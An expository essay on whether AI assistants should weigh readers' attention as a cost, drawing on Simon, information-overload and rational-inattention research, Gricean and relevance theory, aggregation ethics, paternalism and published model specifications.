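# Human attention as a cost AI assistants should weigh when they inform or persuade

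## What attention scarcity is and what cheap text changes

Attention cost is the time and mental effort a person spends taking in and judging a piece of text. Writers used to put in a lot of time and effort too, since composing a page usually takes longer than reading it. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that write on request, now do most of the writer's work. Companies that sell access to the underlying models charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) reports prices of about $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A 1,200-word memo is roughly 1,600 tokens, so an expensive model writes it for about four cents and the cheapest for a small fraction of one cent, but a person still takes as long to read it as before.

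The people who design AI assistants have to decide whether an assistant should consider how much attention readers must give its text. Most of the terms for discussing this question come from organisation theory and economics, where scholars studied scarce attention decades before language models existed.

### Simon's lecture

In his 1971 lecture *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce because the rabbits eat it.

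Recipients therefore bear most of the cost. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces a passage in which Simon asks his friends to work out what the *New York Times* costs them, including the time they spend reading it. The total alarms them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. Simon allows that the benefits might still outweigh the costs, which people who quote his famous line tend to leave out.

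Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, trace this idea to Simon's 1947 book on administration, which drew on the psychologist William James. For James, attention implied "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". On that account, even a pleasant and useful text takes the reader's attention away from something else.

Simon concluded that a computer or a new department reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out, or in his words if "it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention* (2025) quotes the two ways he thought a system could do this: by receiving and storing material that other people would otherwise have had to take in, or by filtering and transforming material so that the output takes fewer hours to absorb than the input. Simon wanted designers to begin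 with how much information a system would withhold, rather than with what it would supply, as they usually do. As a warning, he described a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. Officials bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the foreign minister could read the messages any faster.

An AI assistant can satisfy or break Simon's rule, depending on the request. It works as what Simon called an information condenser when someone asks it to reduce sixty pages to one, but as the fast printer when someone asks it to turn three bullet points into four pages.

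Simon's fellow panellists had reservations. The political scientist Karl Deutsch thought Simon was too ready to discard material, since abstractions can lose their meaning without the history behind them. He also argued that organisations need some redundancy so that no single bottleneck removes something important. The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that one can swindle unwary shareholders with financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Readers may still miss an important sentence because a summary cut it or a full disclosure buried it.

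### Overload, and choosing what to ignore

Information overload occurs when more information makes a person's decisions or understanding worse. The usual reference is a review by Eppler and Mengis, *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (2003), which appeared in a journal as *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004). They found 548 articles in a database of business journals and narrowed them to 97, from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation science.

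The central finding in that literature is that decision quality follows an upside-down U, rising as a person receives more information, then peaking and falling. Past the peak, the person stops using new material in the decision, loses track of priorities and finds earlier material harder to recall. Under a common definition, overload begins when a task requires more information than the person can process in the time available.

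Eppler and Mengis acknowledge that several researchers disputed the curve, but they call it "finally confirmed", which looks too strong. In experiments by Hahn and colleagues, more information made decisions worse only when people were short of time; without time pressure, it kept helping. The peak also depends on the material, since novel or ambiguous information adds more load, and on the person, since handling a fairly heavy load can increase capacity up to a point. So the curve doesn't justify a universal word limit. Overload is also different from attention cost, because a reader well short of the peak still uses attention on every page, even if every page improves their decision.

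Economists have modelled the same scarcity as a matter of choice. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) treated a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, who cannot respond to everything. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, give the version now in general use. The person decides what to attend to so as to maximise

E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(y; x)

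In this formula, x is the fact the person does not know, such as whether a job applicant is good, and y is the action, hiring or not hiring. U is the payoff from that action given that fact, and E averages it over everything that might turn out to be true. I(y; x), called mutual information, measures how much attention reduces the person's uncertainty about x on average. The formula subtracts λ from the expected payoff for each unit of that reduction, to account for the attention it takes.

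For example, suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the attention needed to take in one unit of information (measured in natural logarithms) is also worth 1, the best policy under the formula is to study the question just enough to be right 73% of the time. If that attention is worth half as much, the figure is 88%. If the attention is valuable enough, or the person is sure enough beforehand, the best policy can be to read nothing and act on the prior belief.

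The penalty in the formula depends on how much information a reader takes in, regardless of how many words carry it. But padding a text makes the reader get through more words for the same information. This works like a rise in λ, so the theory predicts that the reader will take in less. The theory fits less well when readers cannot judge in advance what is worth their attention. Someone who opens an unfamiliar memo often has to read for several minutes to learn that it wasn't worth reading.

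### Capturing attention and spending it

Most public argument about attention concerns the companies that capture it. A social media feed built for engagement earns money while people stay, so its designers look for whatever keeps them there. *Condensing The Iceberg* borrows the writer Chris Hayes's distinction between "grabbing" attention and "holding" it, and uses short videos on Twitter as an example of grabbing. Moving images draw the eye more than text does, whether or not the subject interests the viewer, so the videos make Twitter worse at condensing information.

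A writer can also waste readers' attention without trying to capture it. Someone who writes a forty-page report that needed only six pages may gain nothing from the extra reading time, but readers still lose those hours. An assistant that writes long answers or many documents can do the same without being designed to increase engagement, so a rule against addictive design would not solve this problem.

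### A simple accounting

The total attention cost of a text is roughly

readers × (words ÷ reading speed + claims checked × time per check)

Suppose an employee sends a 1,200-word memo to 40 colleagues who read 240 words a minute. Each colleague takes five minutes to read it, for a total of 200 minutes, whether the memo took two hours to write or one minute.

The reading speed is realistic. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, well under the 300 that textbooks used to give. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The group would spend a total of about 274 minutes on the memo at the slower speed and 160 at the faster one. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower on average.

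Checking can easily take longer than reading. If each of the 40 colleagues looks up three claims at four minutes apiece, that adds 480 minutes and brings the total to 680. If one colleague checks and the others trust the result, it adds 12 minutes. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) similarly distinguishes screening, a quick and shallow look at many items such as scanning abstracts, from verification, a slow and accurate check of a few. Most readers can screen far more items than they can verify.

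The formula is crude because people skim and skip, and texts with the same word count may take different amounts of effort. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), a model trained on eye-tracking data predicted that AI rewrites take slightly less time to read in total but more time per word. The formula also leaves out benefits, and the memo may well be worth 200 minutes.

For a single memo, faster writing is a gain, because the combined time of writer and readers drops from 320 minutes to 201. The problem arises when people use the time they save to write more. An employee can now produce 120 memos in the two hours that one used to take, and the same 40 colleagues would need a combined 400 hours to read them. An employee who instead spent half an hour cutting one memo to 600 words would save those colleagues a combined 100 minutes.

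### When writing gets cheaper than checking

Economists studied a version of this before language models, in junk mail, spam and telemarketing. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models people who decide how much attention to give their messages based on how useful the average message is. A worthless message therefore wastes the time spent reading it and also lowers the average, which makes people less willing to open other messages. Raising the cost of sending can improve the mix enough that people examine more of what they receive.

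In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific papers. Each author has a reputation, defined as the probability that their paper is correct. A reader can ignore the paper, use it on trust, or make the effort to verify it. Verifying makes sense only when the author's reputation is middling, because a paper by an author with a very poor reputation is not worth the effort and one by an author with an excellent reputation hardly needs checking. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and a false one does damage of 2. If the effort of checking equals 0.2 on the same scale, readers verify papers by authors whose reputations lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If it equals 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.5 and 0.75, and at two-thirds it disappears.

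When writing takes less effort, more papers compete for a fixed amount of attention, so readers give up more to check each one. The number of papers grows without limit while the number verified stays the same, so the verified share falls towards zero. Readers then believe authors above a certain reputation and ignore everyone else. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues that suggests how much an author's name already matters. When a paper listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author.

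The process can reverse if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper proportionally faster than the effort needed to write one. The band then widens, and unknown authors get read again. Whether AI can solve the problem it has created therefore depends on which falls faster, and the model leaves that open. AI summaries could also help, but if independent papers are right 80% of the time, a summary that reports the majority view becomes unreliable once more than 37.5% of the literature repeats one AI's answer. Kuhle also assumes that ignoring a paper takes no attention, although deciding what to ignore takes some.

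Text that takes little effort to produce also weakens a signal readers relied on. They could once assume that the writer had worked harder on a page than they would have to, and that this effort reflected thought. In guidance for the computer company Oxide, Bryan Cantrill calls this a social contract that machine-written prose undermines. Cantrill's *The revolt of the reader* (2026) cites a survey of 668 developers in which 78% said they stop reading as soon as they detect AI text. Those developers chose to answer, so the survey may overrepresent people who dislike such text.

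### Users, third parties and specifications

The user is the person who asks the assistant for something. A user who asks a one-line question and gets 900 words back uses their own attention to read the answer, and can ask for less next time. A third party is someone who did not ask for the text but has to read or process it. In the memo example, the employee is the user and the 40 colleagues are third parties.

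Volunteers who maintain free software are third parties too when strangers send them AI-written code. *Writing LLM-created code*, the Rust project's guidance for contributors to its programming language, lists "overwhelming volume" among the main risks and reminds contributors that a person has to review and understand each change. It tells them to find a reviewer who volunteers before they write anything, so the reviewer has at least agreed to spend the time.

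An alignment specification is a document that a developer publishes to describe how its models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. A specification can cover how long answers should be, when a model should follow a user's instructions and what it owes to people outside the conversation. The employee and the developer can instruct the assistant that wrote the memo, but the 40 colleagues cannot.

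## The view that an assistant should count the reader's attention as a cost

One proposal is that an assistant should count the attention of everyone who reads its writing as a cost, from the user to the 40 colleagues who receive a memo. The arguments for this concern what readers give up, the norms of ordinary conversation, people's freedom to direct their own attention, and the number of people who might read an assistant's output. They differ in strength and do not all support the same rule.

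### What readers give up

Someone who reads a page could have spent the time on something else. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018), a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, describes the cost of attention as "possible futures forgone". One example is a parent who watches another episode of *Game of Thrones* when they could have talked with an anxious child. How much a reader gives up depends on their alternatives, so a nurse in the middle of a shift gives up more to read a five-minute memo than someone waiting for a train.

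Most people think they need a reason to spend someone else's money. Time is harder to replace than money, so a writer also needs a reason for every page that readers could have done without.

Readers can stop once they have seen enough to judge the text, but an employee may not feel free to ignore a colleague's memo. Readers can also lose more time than they spend reading. Williams reports that people take 23 minutes on average to regain focus after an interruption. A message that an assistant sends unprompted might interrupt the user, though an answer the user is waiting for does not.

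### Saying as much as the conversation needs

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation is usually cooperative, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means. He described this cooperation as a set of maxims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* summarises. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and a maxim of manner is to avoid wordiness.

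A two-page reply to a two-sentence question breaks at least the second maxim of quantity, though Grice was unsure about that maxim. In the 1975 passage that *logic and conversation* (2020) quotes, he allows that saying too much might be "merely a waste of time" and not a failure of cooperation. He answered that the extra material can raise side issues and can mislead listeners, who assume that the speaker had some point in including it. He also suspected that the maxim of relation already had the same effect. Calling the excess a waste of time concedes a good deal to anyone who thinks attention matters, since wasted time is what they object to.

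Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber dropped Grice's maxims but kept the idea of relevance. *Relevance Theory* (2004) defines information as more relevant to a person the more worthwhile conclusions it gives them and the less effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, phones her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully tell her that it is meat, that it is chicken, or that either it is chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. The second reply is more relevant than the first because she learns more from it, and more relevant than the third because the third, like padded text, takes more work to tell her the same thing.

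Speakers ask for their audience's attention with every utterance, so on this theory they implicitly promise that their words are worth the effort of processing and are the most relevant ones they were able and willing to produce. A busy person who writes a long email can partly excuse its length by the words "able and willing", because cutting takes time. An assistant can shorten a draft in seconds, so it has less of an excuse, although it may not know which parts a particular reader needs.

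This does not yet establish a duty. Wilson and Sperber describe human cognition, and they point out that even a liar wants the audience to think the words are worth processing. Honesty is the obvious candidate for the missing premise. If sending a text implies that it is worth reading, then someone who sends one with no reason to believe so creates a false impression. This argument gets weaker as readers learn to distrust machine-written prose. The developers who said in Cantrill's survey that they stop reading once they detect AI text no longer presume that such text is worth reading.

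Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, apply Grice's maxims to AI. They find a strong initial case for building conversational systems that follow the maxims, including the maxim of quantity, but add that what counts as following them depends on the setting. For example, a journal article needs more precision and support than a school textbook on the same subject. The linguist Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, argues that the words "as is required" in the maxim of quantity already depend on what is relevant, so the maxim gives no independent measure of how much is enough. The conversational argument therefore supports matching length to purpose but does not set a word count.

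### Freedom of attention

Williams's argument goes beyond opportunity cost. Drawing on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, he argues that freedom of speech means little without freedom of attention, because people who cannot direct their own attention cannot form the views they are free to express. He mainly criticises products that companies design to maximise time on screen, a goal no user has for themselves.

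This supports counting attention as a cost, but less strongly than it first appears to. Williams says the main danger of abundant information is that people lose control of their attention, and that using it up matters less. He compares it to the video game Tetris, where a player can survive a misplaced brick but loses once the bricks fall too fast to steer. A long-winded answer is closer to the misplaced brick. But Williams also judges a technology by whether it helps people do what they set out to do, and an assistant that buries a simple answer fails that test in a small way. He also thinks people overlook small distractions because each is bite-sized, like a single potato chip.

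Other philosophers have tried to establish a right. Chomanski (2022), in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy*, argues in three steps:

1. People have a right to bodily integrity, meaning a right against significant interference with their bodies to which they have not consented.
2. Whatever justifies that right, such as self-ownership or an interest in autonomy, justifies a similar right over the mind.
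3. Attention is central to how the mind works, so the right over the mind includes a right to attention.

The resulting right lets people direct their attention as they please and gives others a duty not to distract them. Someone who talks loudly through a play violates the right, but a newspaper's garish headline is too slight a distraction to violate it. Chomanski sets no exact threshold but says interference is probably insignificant if it is brief, rare, harmless or easy to avoid. People can waive the right, as a basketball player does by agreeing to shoot free throws in front of a hostile crowd. An emergency can override it, as when paramedics' sirens disturb someone reading in a park.

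By that standard, a padded answer does not violate the user's rights, because the user asked for it and can stop reading. A colleague who gets one bloated memo probably has no claim either, since a job can include some duty to read what colleagues send. The clearest candidates for such a claim are people who receive a steady flow of machine-written text they did not invite and cannot easily avoid. Volunteer software maintainers come close, but they have waived part of their claim by inviting contributions.

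Philosophers also dispute whether such a right exists. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* responds to two objections from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel. The first is that more familiar rights already provide the same protection. The second is that the right would demand too much, since people are not generally obliged to leave each other's minds alone. The second objection is strong when applied to text, because all writing tries to affect what someone thinks about, and a strict right against that would forbid most writing.

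### Ten seconds, a billion times

At the average reading speed, 40 words take about ten seconds to read. If an assistant has a billion users and each of them reads 40 needless words a day, together they lose ten billion seconds, or about 2.8 million hours, every day. A person who lives to 80 and is awake 16 hours a day has about 467,000 waking hours, so the daily loss equals about six waking lifetimes.

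Sceptics of this sum can argue either that ten seconds makes no difference to anyone, or that it makes a tiny difference but a billion tiny differences don't add up to a serious wrong.

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* is mostly relevant to the claim that ten seconds makes no difference. In his best-known case, retold in the New Statesman, each of a thousand torturers raises the pain of all thousand victims by one step out of a thousand. No victim can feel a single step, but together the steps leave them all in agony. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to ignore effects because they are imperceptible. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees and raises the same issue about people allegedly harmed too slightly to notice by the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak.

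Parfit had held that an act that harms no one may still be wrong, a claim that *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines. He had explained this by appealing to the harm that a group of people do together, but in a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew that appeal and wrote that the mistake had been his own. If that is right, each act has to count for the difference it makes itself. A ten-second delay can still matter by this standard. If people can only use free time in ten-minute blocks, the delay usually makes no difference, but about one time in sixty it takes away a whole block, so the average loss is still ten seconds.

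A developer has even less excuse than any one of the thousand torturers for calling its contribution negligible, because it alone decides how long its model's answers usually are and so makes the whole difference.

Parfit's case does not settle whether the losses add up across people, because his thousand small steps all harm the same victim, who ends up in agony, whereas the billion delays take ten seconds each from a billion different people. Jeff McMahan's chapter *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* describes a debate over whether negligibly harming each of many people could ever be as seriously wrong as substantially harming one. Many philosophers think not. An essay in The New York Review of Books explains that contractualists understand morality as what people owe to one another as equals, rather than as producing the best total. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a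 technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that someone should rescue the technician at once, even if this interrupts the match for any number of viewers, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with the technician's.

This reply is persuasive, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Anti-aggregation is a view about conflicts between a large claim and many small ones, and cutting needless words involves no such conflict. Each reader has a slight complaint about the words and nobody has a complaint against cutting them, so a contractualist can agree that they should be cut.

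The disagreement matters when the extra words help someone. Suppose the ten seconds are spent reading a safety warning that saves one life a day among the billion readers. Someone who simply adds up the time would delete the warning, because reading it takes up six waking lifetimes and saves at most one. An anti-aggregationist would keep it, and most people would probably agree. A large audience is therefore a good reason for developers to remove words that help nobody, but a much weaker reason to remove words that a few people badly need.

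Small losses can also add up for one person, as they do for Parfit's victims. Someone who reads 50 texts a day, each with ten seconds of padding, loses about 50 hours a year, more than a working week. No single text causes much of that loss, but the reader still has a substantial complaint, and it doesn't depend on adding up losses across people.

### Reading for its own sake

People read novels, letters and long essays because they enjoy them, and calling that time a cost can sound philistine. Grice's framework already has trouble with friendly small talk, whose only real purpose, according to *Logic and Conversation*, is to spend time agreeably. Literature raises a similar difficulty for relevance theory. Wilson answers that a poem's effects consist of many tiny changes in what the reader thinks, so effect can still be weighed against effort. The journal paper *Relevance* disagrees and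 proposes that humans have two ways of expressing and interpreting information, only one of which works mainly through such changes.

Defenders of the attention view do not need to win that argument, because a cost is something a person gives up, and people give things up for pleasures all the time. When a user asks for a ghost story, the reading is the benefit, and a two-sentence story would be a failure. The same holds for a student who asks for a full derivation in order to learn by working through it. The objection does defeat any version of the view on which an assistant should minimise reading time.

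Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending*. Drawing on Buddhist philosophy, they object to treating attention as a commodity. They also find the language of individual rights too narrow because it still treats attention as a resource that someone owns. They see attending as a practice tied to a person's moral outlook and surroundings, and they want it directed at relieving suffering. Their view gives an assistant no reason to waste people's time, but even one that counted minutes perfectly could still fail by their standard if it saved people time and left them attending to trivial things.

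### What writers on AI ethics have proposed

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) were early to argue that a well-aligned assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They also ask designers to keep the needs of non-users in mind. By this principle, the assistant owes the 40 colleagues some consideration. To reach the attention view, one must add that people have claims about their reading time, and then decide how much those claims weigh against what the user wants.

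Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, puts societal cognitive overload at the centre of AI safety. Lahlou defines it as a state in which individuals, institutions and even governments face more than they can process and make worse decisions as a result. Lahlou argues that overloaded institutions cannot govern AI well and that badly governed AI adds to the load, so reducing overload is a precondition for handling larger risks, including existential ones. Lahlou also expects AI to help, through filters, summaries and tools for public deliberation.

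If the loop is real, a needless page does harm beyond the time it takes, because it leaves a regulator or a voter less able to deal with everything else. But Lahlou groups together very different things, from disinformation to fear of unemployment to doubts about the meaning of human life, and relies on other people's research without measuring the total. The paper is about societies and their institutions, so it gives a reason to care about attention but little guidance on how long an assistant's answer should be.

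Researchers who build agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have come closer to a working rule. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, studied the questions that agents put to users along the way. They score an agent by

utility = task reward − λ × attention cost

Here λ is how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges who had a preference agreed 75% of the time with the measure about which took more effort. Across eight models in customer-service tasks with simulated users, a limit of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36% to 73% and kept 86%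 to 94% of the reward. Whether the saved attention is worth the lost reward depends on λ, which differs between users and which the agent does not know in advance.

The number of questions an assistant asks doesn't fully measure the attention it uses. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models several agents sharing one human, finds that the best policy sometimes asks more often, for example when agents can withdraw questions they have since resolved themselves. It recommends counting the attention each question uses against asking it. The same idea could apply to answers, which use attention needlessly when they are too long.

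### A constraint, a cost or a default

A duty to respect attention could take three forms. It could be a side constraint, a limit that the assistant may not cross for the sake of other goals. It could be a cost, which would count against a longer text but could be outweighed by a large enough benefit. Or it could be a default, which the assistant would follow unless instructed otherwise.

A user might ask whether to change the temperature when using a conventional-oven recipe in a fan oven. Two sentences are enough to tell them to lower it by about 20°C, for example from 200°C to 180°C, and take about six seconds to read. The assistant could also write two pages explaining how fans move heat, with a conversion table and advice on cakes. At 1,000 words, those would take about four minutes to read.

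Under a side constraint, the assistant must not send the two pages, even if they would do this user some good. Unless the constraint has an exception for consent, it would also stop the assistant from sending them to a keen baker who asked for them, which could be criticized as paternalistic. With that exception, it looks much like the right Chomanski describes, and the user's four minutes hardly reach his threshold. A constraint makes more sense in extreme cases, such as an agent that sends thousands of strangers messages they cannot easily avoid.

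If attention is a cost, the assistant has to estimate whether the extra pages of a long answer are worth the time they take to read. Suppose reading them takes about four minutes, and one reader in 20 gets ten minutes' worth of value from them while the others get nothing. The average benefit is then only 30 seconds, and the long answer would break even only if about two readers in five found it that useful. If the assistant puts the answer first, most people will stop there and lose very little time. If the question concerns a drug dose, an extra sentence about a dangerous interaction could easily be worth reading.

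By default, the assistant gives the two sentences, perhaps with a short offer to explain, and the baker who wants two pages asks for them. The assistant then doesn't need to know λ in Zhang and colleagues' formula beforehand, because users who value detail more than time can say so in a few words. This approach also fits the *Onlife Manifesto*, a 2015 report funded by the European Commission, which calls for default settings that "respect and protect attentional capabilities", as quoted by Williams.

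The arguments mostly support treating attention as a cost, and a default is the practical way to apply this to users. Opportunity cost and relevance theory both describe weighing benefit against effort, so they give little support to an absolute limit. The scale argument is about a developer's choice of usual behaviour, which is a default.

Defaults do less to protect third parties such as the 40 colleagues, because only the employee can override them. If the colleagues' time counts at all, the assistant has to keep giving it some weight after the employee has given an instruction. The mildest way to do this is to mention once that cutting the 1,200-word memo in half would save its readers a combined 100 minutes, and then write whichever version the employee chooses.

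## The view that the user decides how much to read

People disagree about who should judge whether a text is worth reading. On one view, a person's attention is their own, so an assistant should supply what its user asks for, at the length the user asks for. If someone wants 5,000 words on the drains of medieval towns, the assistant writes 5,000 words, even if it would not have thought the subject worth the 21 minutes they take to read. People who hold this view can agree that reading uses up time and attention, but they want the reader to decide whether the text is worth it.

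### OpenAI's case for following instructions

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a general argument of this kind. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. Models should instead follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models and from users. When instructions conflict, models should follow the higher-ranked source, even if some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

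OpenAI says it does this because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI says the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

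OpenAI was writing about instructions in general, but its reasoning also applies to length. An assistant that cut a requested report because the world already has too much to read would be acting on a view of the social good that its user never asked it to apply. OpenAI also lists depth and format among the things users can steer. It says it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", so following the user's wishes is not the same as trying to keep the user reading.

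OpenAI does set some rules that users cannot override, such as a ban on helping to build bombs, so it already makes some moral judgements on society's behalf. But it says it limits intellectual freedom only where it thinks this is necessary, and withholding a few needless pages that one person asked to read is far from necessary.

### Readers differ

Suppose half the people who ask about a drug are patients who want 100 words, and half are pharmacists who want 1,000. An assistant that always writes 550 words gives each patient 450 words too many, which take nearly two minutes to read, and each pharmacist 450 too few. No single length suits both groups. Users can solve this problem by saying what they want. The assistant often can't solve it alone because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with the answer.

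This is a good argument against a universal word limit, but few people who think assistants should weigh readers' attention want such a limit. They want the assistant to estimate what each reader needs, which it can do better if it remembers past conversations. Users also know more about their own time than about the material. A patient who asks for 100 words may not know to ask about a dangerous interaction, so the assistant should mention it even if that takes an extra sentence.

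### Who chooses what to leave out

Suppose a user asks whether their town should approve a wind farm, and there are a dozen serious arguments. If the assistant decides that the question deserves 200 words, it might include only four of them. The user then forms a view without the other eight and may not know they exist. Newspaper editors also leave arguments out, but they don't all cut the same ones, whereas one widely used model might give much the same four to everyone who asks.

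*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper about social media feed algorithms, describes control over what people see as a new social power, because attention is limited. This control affects which communities people join, what they feel and what they believe. Similarly, when OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, it wrote that its models should empower users to make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". An assistant can steer people without an agenda, though, if it consistently leaves out the kind of argument it finds less interesting.

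Letting the user set the length removes only part of this power. If someone asks for 200 words about the wind farm, the assistant still chooses which four arguments to include. If they ask for all twelve, it still chooses the order, and they may stop reading after five. But people who ask for a short answer at least know that they are getting a selection. If the assistant shortens an answer without being asked, it can tell them that it has covered four of about twelve arguments. That takes a few seconds to read and lets the user ask for the rest.

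### Paternalism

Withholding text for the reader's own good also looks paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) offers a standard definition. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by omitting to do it, if:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it; and
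3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Suppose a user who is choosing a mortgage asks for a 2,000-word explanation, and the assistant sends 300 words because it thinks the user has better things to do. The user hasn't consented, and the assistant has no other reason for the cut. It is less clear whether the assistant has interfered with the user's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts withholding information as interference when the person has a right to it. But it also describes a father who leaves one child's share of his estate in a sibling's hands because the child is bad with money. It doubts that this interferes with the child's liberty, because the child had no legal claim to the share. Similarly, the user may have no right to the other 1,700 words. *Internal and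 External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interfering with someone's decision-making. On that definition the cut is paternalistic, since the user wanted the material to make a decision.

In his essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in John Stuart Mill's work. The first is utilitarian and appeals to the consequences of interfering. Dworkin thinks it can establish only a presumption against interference. The second gives free choice a value of its own. An AI assistant might one day predict better than its users which pages they will be glad to have read. That would weaken the utilitarian argument, but not an argument from the value of choosing for oneself.

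Even people who reject most paternalism usually allow a mild form of it. In Mill's example, someone who speaks only Japanese is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A bystander who cannot explain the danger may hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about it, but must let them cross if they know and still want to. An assistant shares a language with its user, so it does not need to withhold anything. It can mention that a 6,000-word report takes about 25 minutes to read, or that the evidence on a subject would fill only two pages, and then write what the user chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats giving people information and good arguments as normally the opposite of paternalism.

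### Attentional agency

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, turn the idea that attention belongs to the reader into something a company could measure. They define attentional agency as the ability to distribute one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Their model has three parties. A reader wants to see things they value, an advocate such as an advertiser wants the reader to see something else, and a platform such as a search engine decides what the reader sees and in what order. The value the reader gets from a given order is

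U = δ₀u₀ + δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + …

Here u₀ is how much this reader values the item in the first position, u₁ the item in the second, and so on. The δs represent how much attention each position gets. They start at 1 and never rise further down the list. The advocate's value, V, has the same form but uses the advocate's own valuations. The platform does not know the reader's tastes exactly, so it picks the order that it expects to give the highest value of

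λU + (1 − λ)V

In this formula λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the platform gives to the reader, and is not the price of attention that λ stood for in earlier formulas. If U_λ and V_λ are the values the platform expects the two parties to get under that weight, then

Pull = U_λ ÷ U₁ and Push = V_λ ÷ V₀

Pull is what the platform does for the reader as a fraction of what it could do for them, and push is the same fraction for the advocate.

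For example, suppose an assistant can show two of three passages, and the reader gives the second passage half as much attention as the first. The reader values the answer to their question at 10, a useful caveat at 6 and a product plug at 0. The advertiser values the plug at 8 and the rest at 0. An assistant that serves only the reader gives the answer and then the caveat, which is worth 10 + 3 = 13 to the reader and nothing to the advertiser. If the assistant weights the reader and the advertiser equally, its best choice is the answer and then the plug. The reader gets 10 of a possible 13, so pull is 77%, and the advertiser gets 4 of a possible 8, so push is 50%.

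More push can never increase pull, but it doesn't always reduce it. An unsolicited email can be worth receiving. If the reader and the advocate want the same things, or care about unrelated things, a platform can fully satisfy both. If their interests are directly opposed, it can serve only one of them.

AI makes this issue more important, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. A search engine ranks whole web pages, but a language model can extract the useful sentences from a page without the advertisements, which helps readers but undermines the way many websites make money. A model that understands a reader better can also help advocates target that reader. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to AI assistants in 2024, they described the advocates as "yet undetermined on most platforms".

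The developer is one party that could decide how much users read. The framework counts safety rules that are not tailored to the individual as pushes, often on behalf of the public, so a rule that shortened everyone's answers for the public's sake would also be a push. A push can be justified, as when a developer blocks instructions for building a weapon, but a developer who shortens everyone's answers is overriding users and needs to justify it.

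The framework is much less useful for judging length. It assumes that no item has negative value, so a worthless paragraph harms the reader only by taking the place of a better one. For an AI answer that people read in full, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest assigning equal attention to everything up to a cutoff and none to anything after it. The formula takes that cutoff as given, even though the dispute is about how long the answer should be. An assistant with no advertisers that rambles because it misjudges its readers could still score 100% for pull, because the measure compares it only with what it could do given its current knowledge of them.

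### Someone still has to choose a default

Most users who ask a question don't say how long the answer should be, so the assistant has to choose a length. The behavioural researchers Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make the same point about choices in general. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and more people will take whatever is there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their argument, any arrangement makes some choices more likely, so somebody has to decide on one.

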